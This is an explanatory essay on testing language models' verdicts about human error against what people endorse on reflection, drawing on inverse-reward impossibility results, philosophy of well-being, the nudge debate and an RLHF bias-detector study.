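# Testing machine judgments of human error against what people endorse on reflection

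## Why a judgment of error needs a check beyond behavior

A worker in her thirties cancels her monthly workplace pension contribution and loses the money her employer added to each payment. An adviser might well call this a mistake, and might be right. She may have forgotten about the employer's share, or given retirement almost no weight because it felt so remote. But she may also have known all of this and wanted the cash more, because she pays for a parent's care or because nobody in her family has lived past sixty. The payroll record would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether she made a mistake.

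Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long asked which human choices count as errors. The question now also arises in machine learning, partly because people can put it to a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), and partly because developers train such models on human choices and would rather not train them on mistakes. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for instance, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scores how likely it is that a person's preference between two options reflects a cognitive bias, and the score changes how much that preference counts in training.

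A *verdict* is a model's statement that a particular choice by a particular person was or was not a mistake. A *reference measure* is whatever a tester compares the verdict with. The person's other behavior is the easiest reference measure to use, but it cannot show on its own whether the choice was a mistake, however long the tester watches. In the worker's case, the tester would check whether the cancellation fits what she does with her money elsewhere.

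### Planner and reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts, a reward and a planner. The *reward* R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* p turns a reward into a policy π, which is a full list of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, bias and carelessness. An observer sees π but needs R to identify mistakes, because a mistake is an action that scores lower under R than another action the person could have taken.

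Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer with perfect knowledge of the environment and of everything the person would do in it. Even then, for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. This can be proved by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The worker's cancellation is therefore consistent with a strong desire for a large pension, if her desires have no effect on what she does.

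Such a planner looks silly, and the natural reply is to prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a thing. Some of the silliest explanations then come out among the simplest that fit:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
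- a "greedy" planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.

These explanations are short because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce the policy, which any explanation that fits must contain. They are absurd as theories of error, because with the zero reward or the greedy planner nobody ever makes a mistake, and with the signs reversed everybody always makes the worst available choice.

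One might hope to throw out the absurd cases by hand and keep the simplest sensible account. The trouble is that every sensible account has a twin. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R), and the two pairs produce identical behavior in every situation. The twin costs only a couple of minus signs in program length, so a preference for simplicity cannot choose between them. With made-up numbers for the pension, the pairs look like this:

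| Planner | Reward for canceling | Reward for continuing | What she does | Verdict that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, takes the higher reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | Cancels | Not a mistake |
| Anti-rational, takes the lower reward | −0.6 | −0.2 | Cancels | A mistake |

Most people would find it plausible that the worker wants a decent retirement and gives too much weight to this month. But that account takes longer to write down than absurd ones, such as that she is anti-rational in everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgment toward it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to state how strong the pull is, why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how susceptible that person is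 to it.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length. One could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol, so the claims hold only for "reasonable" languages. The claim that the sensible account is always the longer one is a conjecture, supported by argument and by many failed attempts to find a short one. The twin with flipped signs is much harder to avoid, since it needs only a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

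Most practical methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually one that is rational apart from some random noise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when that assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward, and Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a system to infer rewards from behavior, using tasks where the reward is already known. This works well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are poor, but it requires known rewards and training behavior of the same kind as the behavior in use. Nobody set the worker's goals the way an experimenter sets a robot's,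 so the known rewards for her would have to come from some other source, and choosing that source is the original problem again.

### Watching longer, or looking inside

In economics, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) make a parallel point in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, that well-being can depend on the options a person had as well as the one they took. Someone who picks candy whenever candy and an apple are both on offer might be happier if only the apple were there, because the presence of candy torments her. She might also never choose to have the candy removed, because that would mean admitting she is weak. Her choices would then never reveal that she would be happier without it.

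An observer can know what people want and still be unable to tell bias from circumstance. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Suppose a worker's pension fund has a good year 80 percent of the time, but a fixed habit of mind makes her register only half of the good years as good. She then experiences good years 40 percent of the time. A worker who registers every year correctly, and whose fund really does have good years 40 percent of the time, would act with the same probabilities at every step if she started with the same beliefs and chose by the same rule. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the actions can distinguish the two workers better than guessing.

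They also show that interference can sometimes help reveal a bias. In confirmation bias, people discount bad news more the surer they already are, so an observer can test for it by giving the user a run of failures. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a confident biased user explains the failures away and carries on. This test doesn't reveal the worker's fixed bias, because she and the clear-sighted worker both register every bad year as bad and learn the same thing from a run of them. These are theorems about idealized learners, and whether passive watching could ever expose confirmation bias is still open.

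Another possible check, at least in principle, is to look inside the head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident manner that he must have the better hand. The two desires are opposites in this hand, but the call fits both. If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior. That works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

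### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Since the mathematics applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which separate what a person wants from how they err and cannot be derived from behavior. They compare this to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

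A modest normative assumption can be enough to identify an error, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's example with coin flips. After three heads in a row, a person prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $85 on tails to one that pays $90 on heads and $120 on tails. When she sees no flips, she chooses the better-paying bet from each pair. If we assume only that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin falls, her choices reveal the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due." That diagnosis also helps in cases where her tastes are unknown. If, after three heads, she gives up five apples on tails for four oranges on tails, we can infer that she likes oranges better, despite her mistaken belief about the odds.

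Without the assumption about dollars, her bets no longer show a mistake, because she may simply enjoy betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational explanation of this kind can always reproduce the behavior. They prefer the explanation with the mistake because it predicts new cases, while the rational one has to be revised for each. That is a good reason to prefer their theory, but no one could have learned it from the coin flips. Many other assumptions could also let an observer infer a mistake from behavior, such as the assumption that later regret shows what a person wanted all along.

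A language model asked for a verdict also needs normative assumptions, and it gets them from human writing. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, a blog post that discusses the Armstrong and Mindermann result, gives an example from chess. The prompt told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Garry Kasparov had made a second-best move against the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether he really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the prompt made the opponent his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The move was the same in both prompts, and GPT-3's knowledge of what prize money and daughters usually mean to people came from its training text.

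This gets around the impossibility result by supplying the missing assumptions, but they may not be the right ones for a given person. Nearly any reader would agree about Kasparov, but the pension case depends on what is unusual about the worker, and a model told only that she canceled will fall back on what people generally write about pensions. One reader of the post objected that text which correctly connects what someone did to what they wanted is rare. Another reran the prompts and got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but varied, unhelpful ones from the original model. So some of the assumptions may come from the people who rated answers during training and from the instructions they were given.

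A model's judgments about people can closely match human judgments even when it predicts people's choices much less accurately. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed models which bundle of candies someone had picked and asked how strongly the pick showed a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, ranked 47 such picks almost exactly as human judges did, with a correlation of 0.97. But when it predicted what people would choose in 9,831 problems about gambles, its predictions correlated with the real choices at only about 0.61. They followed the option with the highest average payoff far more closely (0.94) than people's choices do (0.48). Liu and colleagues connect the two findings by noting that people also expect others to be more rational than they are, so a model that shares this expectation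 sounds right to them.

The models date from 2024 and gambles are very different from pensions, so we can infer little about current systems from the numbers. The existence of a gap between the two tasks matters more than its size. An observer who expects people to be rational will tend to assume the worker cancelled because she wasn't interested in retirement, and other people may agree. Their agreement shows that the explanation is familiar, but is weak evidence that it is true of her.

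### What a verdict could agree with

Testing a verdict requires deciding what it should agree with, and three quite different things go by the name of the right answer.

One possible check is a textbook rule. Decision theory has *choice axioms*, which are rules of consistency. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes and criticizes a common practice in behavioral economics, which treats choices that break such rules as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. The worker may break no axiom by canceling, but turning down her employer's money would still go against the advice in a finance textbook.

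A verdict might instead agree with a measured outcome, such as how much money she has at sixty-seven. Outcomes are concrete, but they depend partly on luck. If the fund collapses, the cancellation will look like a good decision, even if she made it because she misread a form.

The third is the person's *reflective endorsement*, meaning her own agreement with the judgment after relevant information, time and thought. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) bases a definition of rationality on a similar idea. Gilboa proposes that a choice is irrational for a person if she is embarrassed by an analysis of it that adds no new facts and that she could have carried out at the time. He expects most people to be embarrassed to learn that the wording of the options changed their choice, and he reports that none of his students who chose this way tried to defend it. He does not expect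 anyone to be embarrassed at failing to play perfect chess. On this view, whether violating transitivity is a mistake is an empirical question with different answers for different people. Gilboa lists as a drawback that the question cannot be answered from behavior alone, since someone has to find out how the person feels about the analysis.

Reflective endorsement is what a verdict about this worker should match if the question is whether *she* made a mistake by her own lights. Nobody can observe it directly. Testers work with reference measures that stand in for it, or for the other two standards:

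- Textbook answers come from logic, probability or decision theory, which fix the correct option in advance.
- Measured outcomes are what happened afterward in money, health or whatever else the choice affected.
- Informed re-choice lets the person make the same choice again after learning something relevant, and records whether it changes.
- Later regret is the person's wish, after the event, to have chosen otherwise.
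- Self-report is the person's answer when someone asks whether the choice was a mistake.
- Third-party consensus is agreement among people other than the chooser about whether it was one.

Some proposals combine self-reports with re-choice. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* argues that the best guide to a person's welfare is the choices they say they would repeat at the time of evaluation. The person does not have to actually choose again.

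Treating any of these as evidence of what the worker would endorse is itself a normative assumption, and it can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann considered asking people about their own rationality and rejected it as a complete solution. People's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. When Slovic and Tversky argued in 1974 for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, some of their participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. If a worker says on Monday that she was right to cancel, and on Friday, after a colleague's retirement party, that she was wrong, a tester needs some reason to believe one report over the other.

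## What endorsing a judgment on reflection means

A worker defended canceling her pension on Monday and called it a mistake on Friday. In between, she had gone to a party but learned nothing new about pensions. To decide which answer to believe, a tester needs an account of good reflection. Philosophers of well-being have worked on this longest, and many of them hold that what is good for a person is whatever she would want under better conditions than the ones she is in.

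### Wanting with full information

People's desires are an unreliable guide to what would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. Someone else may not want to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. *Full-information theories* handle both cases by basing a person's good on what she would want if she knew what her options were like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two things is the one a person prefers for its own sake, leaving morality aside, once she is fully acquainted with both.

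In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, the desires that matter are those a person would still have after repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy," a phrase Loeb (1995) quotes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's story of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. One thing about the professor keeps him from preferring the new job, and Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer it after the therapy. The worker could do the same by picturing in detail, more than once, living at seventy on what she will have, and also what her parent would go without if she kept paying in. If she still cared little about retirement, canceling was not a mistake by Brandt's standard.

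Peter Railton's 1986 version uses an imaginary adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, quotes the central passage. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own makeup, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

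This detour avoids the *conditional fallacy*, the mistake of imagining better conditions that change the very thing one is asking about. If we simply asked what the worker would want if she knew everything, the answer would not include a financial adviser, because she would have no use for one, however badly she needs one now. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses a laborer who would love mathematics if he were fully informed. That is a poor reason to send him to mathematics lectures as he is now, and A+ can allow for the difference between him and his informed self.

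David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should care what a person would want under better conditions. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to check the batteries. Similarly, Enoch argued, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, we have no reason to improve them first unless we already think there is an independent answer that they should match.

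Sobel replies by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavor is like, without assuming that she ought to like one more than another. A desire based on a false picture of a thing is in a sense not a desire for that thing. His reply suggests that testers should include a condition only if it makes the person's picture of her options more accurate. This rule would allow a forecast of the worker's income at sixty-seven, but not photographs of destitute pensioners chosen because they reliably make people sorry they canceled.

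### Why no single viewpoint is complete

Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that nobody could have the complete picture these theories require. To know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which she can do only once.

The same difficulty affects whole lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, considers how an idealized judge might learn what her possible lives are like. If she doesn't live them, she misses whatever only experience can teach. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, each new life feels different because of the earlier ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has opinions formed from different standpoints and no obvious way to weigh them. Murphy (1999) quotes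 Sobel's claim that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value."

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that the idealized self could speak for the actual one. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser must have empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, but she may have none herself. If she doesn't, she has no reason to care what the adviser wants for her, any more than someone who hates chocolate must order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

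Rosati also questioned whether the idea of the adviser makes sense. Suppose someone must choose between a life of attending closely to other people's feelings and one of stubbornly ignoring them. Either choice will develop some of her own feelings and stifle others, and it takes a different sort of person to fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

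Norlin thinks this shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions," in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. *Against utilitarianism* similarly suggests dropping the requirement that the idealized judge never be wrong.

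Testers have to accept this weaker standard anyway, since no one can produce an A+. They can give the worker a pension forecast and a calm week to think. But the answer then depends on which information happens to be available. Loeb objected that if only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lived.

### Choices and circumstances that change the chooser

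Sometimes the information that matters most comes only from living with the choice. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they love it and urge you to join them, but they say they can't explain it to a human. Paul doubts that you can rely on their testimony alone, because their preferences are now those of vampires. She thinks people face a similar choice when they decide whether to have a first child, as does a man who has never heard, and has built much of his life around the Deaf community, when he decides whether to get a cochlear implant. He could not learn what hearing is like by thinking more carefully.

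*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out L. A. Paul's argument in two premises. You can know what an experience is like only by having it, and you can estimate the value to you of what it is like only if you know what it is like. So you cannot estimate that value in advance. Some new experiences teach a person something but leave her otherwise much the same, like tasting durian, a fruit some people love and others find disgusting. Others change her core preferences, as becoming a nun might.

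When a choice changes what someone cares about, she judges it afterward by her new values. Even if every new vampire is delighted, that doesn't show whether a human was wrong to hesitate before becoming one. Paul considers relying on statistics about how people in general respond, but finds this unsatisfying for a decision about one's own life. She suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. A tester can at least ask people whether they want this before they choose. Canceling the pension is a milder case because it hardly changes who the worker is, although thirty years of aging will.

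People's preferences also adjust to what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences *adaptive* and distinguished them from deliberate efforts to want what one can get. Adaptation happens without the person noticing and tends to make her think less of what she can't have, whereas someone who tries to be content looks for more to like in what she has.

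Suppose nobody in the worker's family ever had savings, and she stopped caring about retirement long ago because she never had a chance at a comfortable one. She could read the forecast, think about it for a month and still say that canceling was right. Her judgment would pass as reflective endorsement even though it came from a lack of options. Thinking longer would not change her mind unless she also had a real chance at a comfortable retirement.

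It is also easy to accuse people of adaptation. An observer who discounted all contentment that developed under limited options would have to discount nearly everyone's, including that of the man who has never heard. A fairer check is to make the missing option available for a while, for example by giving the worker a year in which she can afford the contributions, and see whether she keeps her view.

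### The economists' dispute

Economists ran into the same problem because people's choices depend on how options are presented. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, describes a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which of those prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being given a mug is no good reason to value it twice as highly, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

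In a framework published in 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one thing as better than another for a person only if she never picks the second when the first is available, across all the situations in which she understood what she was choosing. They discard choices made without that understanding. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, when the traffic comes from the right. His step into the road isn't evidence that he wanted to be hit. But when a person's choices conflict and she understood all of them, Bernheim and Rangel discard none. If one person held both of the mug values and the price were $5, she would take the money in one situation and keep the mug in the other. They would then rank neither above the other, and so could not call either choice a mistake.

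Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) recommends *nudges*, which are changes in how options are presented that leave all of them open. Nudges are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves." The book describes bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. A person with all four would be close to Railton's A+.

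Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that the description assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that makes the errors, and that economists who write this way take the inner agent's rationality for granted without offering any psychology of it. They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers confused by the tariffs fail to pick the cheapest. These options can be ranked by price, regardless of the customer's state of mind.

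Snacks have no such ranking. In a 1998 field experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hungry people imagine a chocolate bar more vividly, and people who have just had lunch may find it hard to imagine being hungry. Calling the afternoon choice a failure of self-control assumes that the worker really wants the healthy snack.

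Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology. But people can usually make their attitudes fit together in more than one way, and the mug owner could become consistent by settling on either price.

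Gilboa's embarrassment criterion avoids the inner agent in another way, by making the actual person the judge. In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, Gilboa describes rationality as "robustness," meaning that a person still likes her decision and keeps it after hearing an analysis of it.

Gilboa's criterion can disagree with full-information theories because the analysis cannot introduce new facts. Suppose the worker canceled her pension without knowing about her employer's share and had no way to find out. If she would have kept it had she known, canceling was bad for her on Brandt's or Railton's account, but Gilboa would not call it irrational. People use "mistake" for both kinds of choice, so a model's verdict could be correct in one sense and wrong in the other.

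Embarrassment also doesn't always show which choice to change. In a well-known puzzle, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. Offered an 11 percent chance of $500,000 or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, many of the same people choose the chance at the larger prize. But the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $500,000 removed from each. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person should therefore take the chance of $2.5 million in both pairs or in neither. Someone who sees this may be embarrassed by her combination of choices, but the theory doesn't identify which one was the error. Her reaction may also depend on how persuasive the explainer is, which is a problem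 for the experiments that have explained such rules to people and let them choose again.

### The same facts in two orders

Sunstein accepts that his own criterion sometimes gives no unique answer. *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes people who already have clear preferences and need help acting on them, people who struggle with self-control, and people who would be content with whichever option a nudge steered them to. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes his example of the last kind. Mary is automatically enrolled in a Bronze health plan, which is cheaper but covers less, and she prefers it. In a parallel world she starts out in the more expensive Gold plan and prefers that.

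A small change makes this a case about the order of information. Suppose Mary isn't in any plan yet, and a benefits officer explains both plans to her in full, one after the other. She pictures herself on the first plan as she hears about it, then judges the second by what she would gain or lose by moving. As made-up numbers, suppose Gold costs $600 a year more, its extra cover is worth $700 a year to her, and she gives losses twice the weight of gains, roughly the ratio in the mug experiment.

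| Order of explanation | Gain from moving to the second plan | Loss from moving, counted double | Her final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze, then Gold | $700 of cover | $1,200 (twice $600 in cost) | Bronze |
| Gold, then Bronze | $600 in savings | $1,400 (twice $700 of cover) | Gold |

Mary finishes with the same facts in both cases, and in both she would say a week later that she had chosen well. The fact that $700 is more than $600 makes Gold the right answer only if the extra weight on losses is an error and not part of what she cares about, and the economists could not settle which it is.

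Sugden (2017), in a reply to Sunstein, defends his charge that *Nudge* shifts between two readings of "as judged by themselves." *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), an outline of the reply, summarizes his main point, that if a person's preferences depend on the context, we cannot use them to decide which context to put her in. In a later version of his paper, Sunstein (2018) suggests that in such cases we might ask what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. But Mary is informed and chooses actively in both rows of the table. Other people's choices might break the tie, but they would be evidence about those people rather than about Mary.

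For Mary, then, "choosing Bronze was a mistake by her own lights" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the order in which she hears the facts. Velleman made the general point about Brandt's theory. No one can know everything, so a person would need a different psychology to do so. There may be many ways to change her psychology that would make this possible, and each could leave her with different wants.

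Some cases are still determinate. With these numbers, Mary ends up with Gold in either order if the extra cover is worth more than $1,200 to her, and with Bronze in either order if it is worth less than $300. The order decides only between those values. It is hard to find out which kind of case she is in, because she can hear the facts for the first time only once, so a tester would have to vary the order across many people like her. Where their final views differ by order, it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for either verdict.

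### What a test must fix in advance

A tester who makes these decisions after hearing the answers can always find conditions under which the person agrees with the verdict. Before asking anyone, the tester should settle:

- Which information the person gets, in what form and in what order. For the worker this might be the employer's share and a pension forecast. If the test follows Gilboa, it has to leave out anything she could not have known when she canceled.
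- How much time she has, how many times the tester will ask, and which answer counts if she changes her mind. A week is probably long enough for the mood of a retirement party to fade, but nobody could say the same of a bereavement.
- Whose later self gives the answer. The worker next month may disagree with the woman she will be at sixty-seven. She might also have become a third woman if she had kept paying in, and no tester can ever interview that one.

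## Tests against textbook answers and measured outcomes

Most tests of verdicts so far use questions with textbook answers instead of interviews. They score a verdict as right if it identifies the answer that differs from the textbook's as the mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and three colleagues, uses this approach in training, where the verdicts affect what a second model learns.

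### From a verdict to a training weight

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to give each answer a number, its reward r, that fits these preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The standard formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how closely choices follow the rewards. If β is 0, the annotator chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. Developers normally use one β for every comparison, which treats people's errors as random noise.

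Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model, which they call the bias detector, estimates D, the probability that the annotator's preference reflects a cognitive bias. D is a verdict in graded form. The weight on the preference is then

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives these weights:

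| D | k(θ − D) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.45 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | −6 | 0.002 |

The formula acts almost like a switch. If the reward model currently rates two answers equally, a preference with a D of 0.20 pushes the model about 400 times as hard as one with a D of 0.60.

The detector scores the answer the annotator preferred, not just the question. In a puzzle from 1983, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. An annotator who makes this error should get a high D. One who has studied statistics and picks the first answer should get a low D, so that her preference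 counts in full. When Horter and colleagues used only the question's tendency to provoke a bias, the trained model gave the textbook answer 9.4 percent of the time on their smaller dataset, no better than with a constant β. Scoring only the preferred answer raised this to 54.6 percent.

### How well the detector did

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of a psychologist and a medical data expert. It covers eight biases, including the error in the Linda puzzle, the gambler's fallacy and the *sunk cost fallacy* (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases on 30 biases. Horter and colleagues dropped one of these, stereotyping, because they regard it as a social bias. They reduced every question to two answers, the textbook one and the one the bias would produce.

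ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher D in 98.0 percent of the BRU pairs, and in more than 93 percent for each of the eight biases. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, was right in 82.2 percent of the CogBias pairs after calibration. Calibration used 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed the model's scores for any bias on which it tended to get the direction wrong. Some of the 82.2 percent is therefore due to those known answers. Even with this help, the model did not do significantly better than chance on five of the 29 biases.

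Horter and colleagues then trained another small model on preferences that favored the biased answer three times out of four. With a constant β of 1, the model learned the bias almost perfectly and gave the textbook answer on CogBias only 1.8 percent of the time. With the adjusted weights, it gave the textbook answer 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before this training. On BRU, the corresponding gain was 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions.

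The benefit depended on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85 percent of the time, adjusting the weights raised the share of textbook answers by more than 80 points over training with a constant β. For the four on which it was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the scores until the detector was right in only 57 percent of pairs, and found that the adjusted weights still did slightly more good than harm. Random errors partly cancel out, but a detector that mistook caution for bias would make the same error about every cautious annotator, and the trained model would learn to be less cautious. The noise test doesn't cover this kind of error, and the calibration step removes the worst examples of it before training.

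### No annotator was there to ask

These results show that a model can recognize textbook biases in textbook questions, but not that anyone would agree with its verdicts, because the annotators were simulated. Horter and colleagues labeled the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. On BRU, a language model had also chosen which wrong answer best fitted each bias. Every test used the textbook answer as the reference.

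Pairwise accuracy is also an easier standard than it sounds, because each pair contains one biased answer by design and the detector only has to rank the two. Suppose it gives the textbook answer a D of 0.30 and the biased one 0.35. That counts as a success, but the weights are 0.95 and 0.82, so the biased preference still counts for nearly as much as the sound one. A detector that gave them D values of 0.70 and 0.90 would also succeed, while treating a good answer as a probable mistake. Real choices don't come in such pairs, and many aren't mistakes. To measure how often a model wrongly flags sound choices, a tester has to include such choices and score each verdict separately.

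The worker who canceled her pension contribution looks like a standard example of someone giving too much weight to the present. A detector that has learned this example could give a high D to everyone who cancels, including someone who needs the money to care for a parent. It could still do very well on questions that leave out such circumstances.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit human feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret people's preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who have limited time and effort to spend, but a model without those limits should not pick up the shortcuts and pass them on to users who may barely question its answers.

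The second point is a good reason to train a chatbot to answer the Linda puzzle correctly. As a defense of the verdicts, the reply works best for such puzzles, since few people would insist that feminist bank tellers outnumber bank tellers. It is weaker for sunk costs. Suppose a man finishes an evening course he no longer enjoys because he has paid for it. Textbooks treat money already spent as irrelevant, but he may care about being someone who finishes what he starts. Experiments can show that many people behave as he does. However, the reply holds only if they also wish they didn't, and some people still reject certain textbook rules after hearing the case for them.

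### Models that expect people to be rational

A verdict also depends on what the model expects a sensible person to do. In the study of gambles by Liu and colleagues, more capable models overestimated people's rationality more. When the models reasoned step by step, the correlation between their predictions and the highest-payoff option was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for the larger Llama-3-70B, and higher still for GPT-4o. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for humans, and closer to what the humans had chosen.

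They suggest the training text may be partly responsible, because editors remove fallacies and mistakes from books and news articles before publication.

Suppose someone takes $5 for certain instead of a 50% chance of $12, which is worth $6 on average. A model that predicted she would gamble can explain her choice in two ways. She may dislike risk, in which case she made no mistake, or she may have misjudged the odds. A model that favors the first explanation will miss real errors, while one that favors the second will report errors that didn't happen. In Liu and colleagues' other task, where models inferred what people like from what they picked, the models behaved more like the first kind. An instruction to look for cognitive bias, like the one Horter and colleagues gave their detector, probably pushes a model toward the second explanation.

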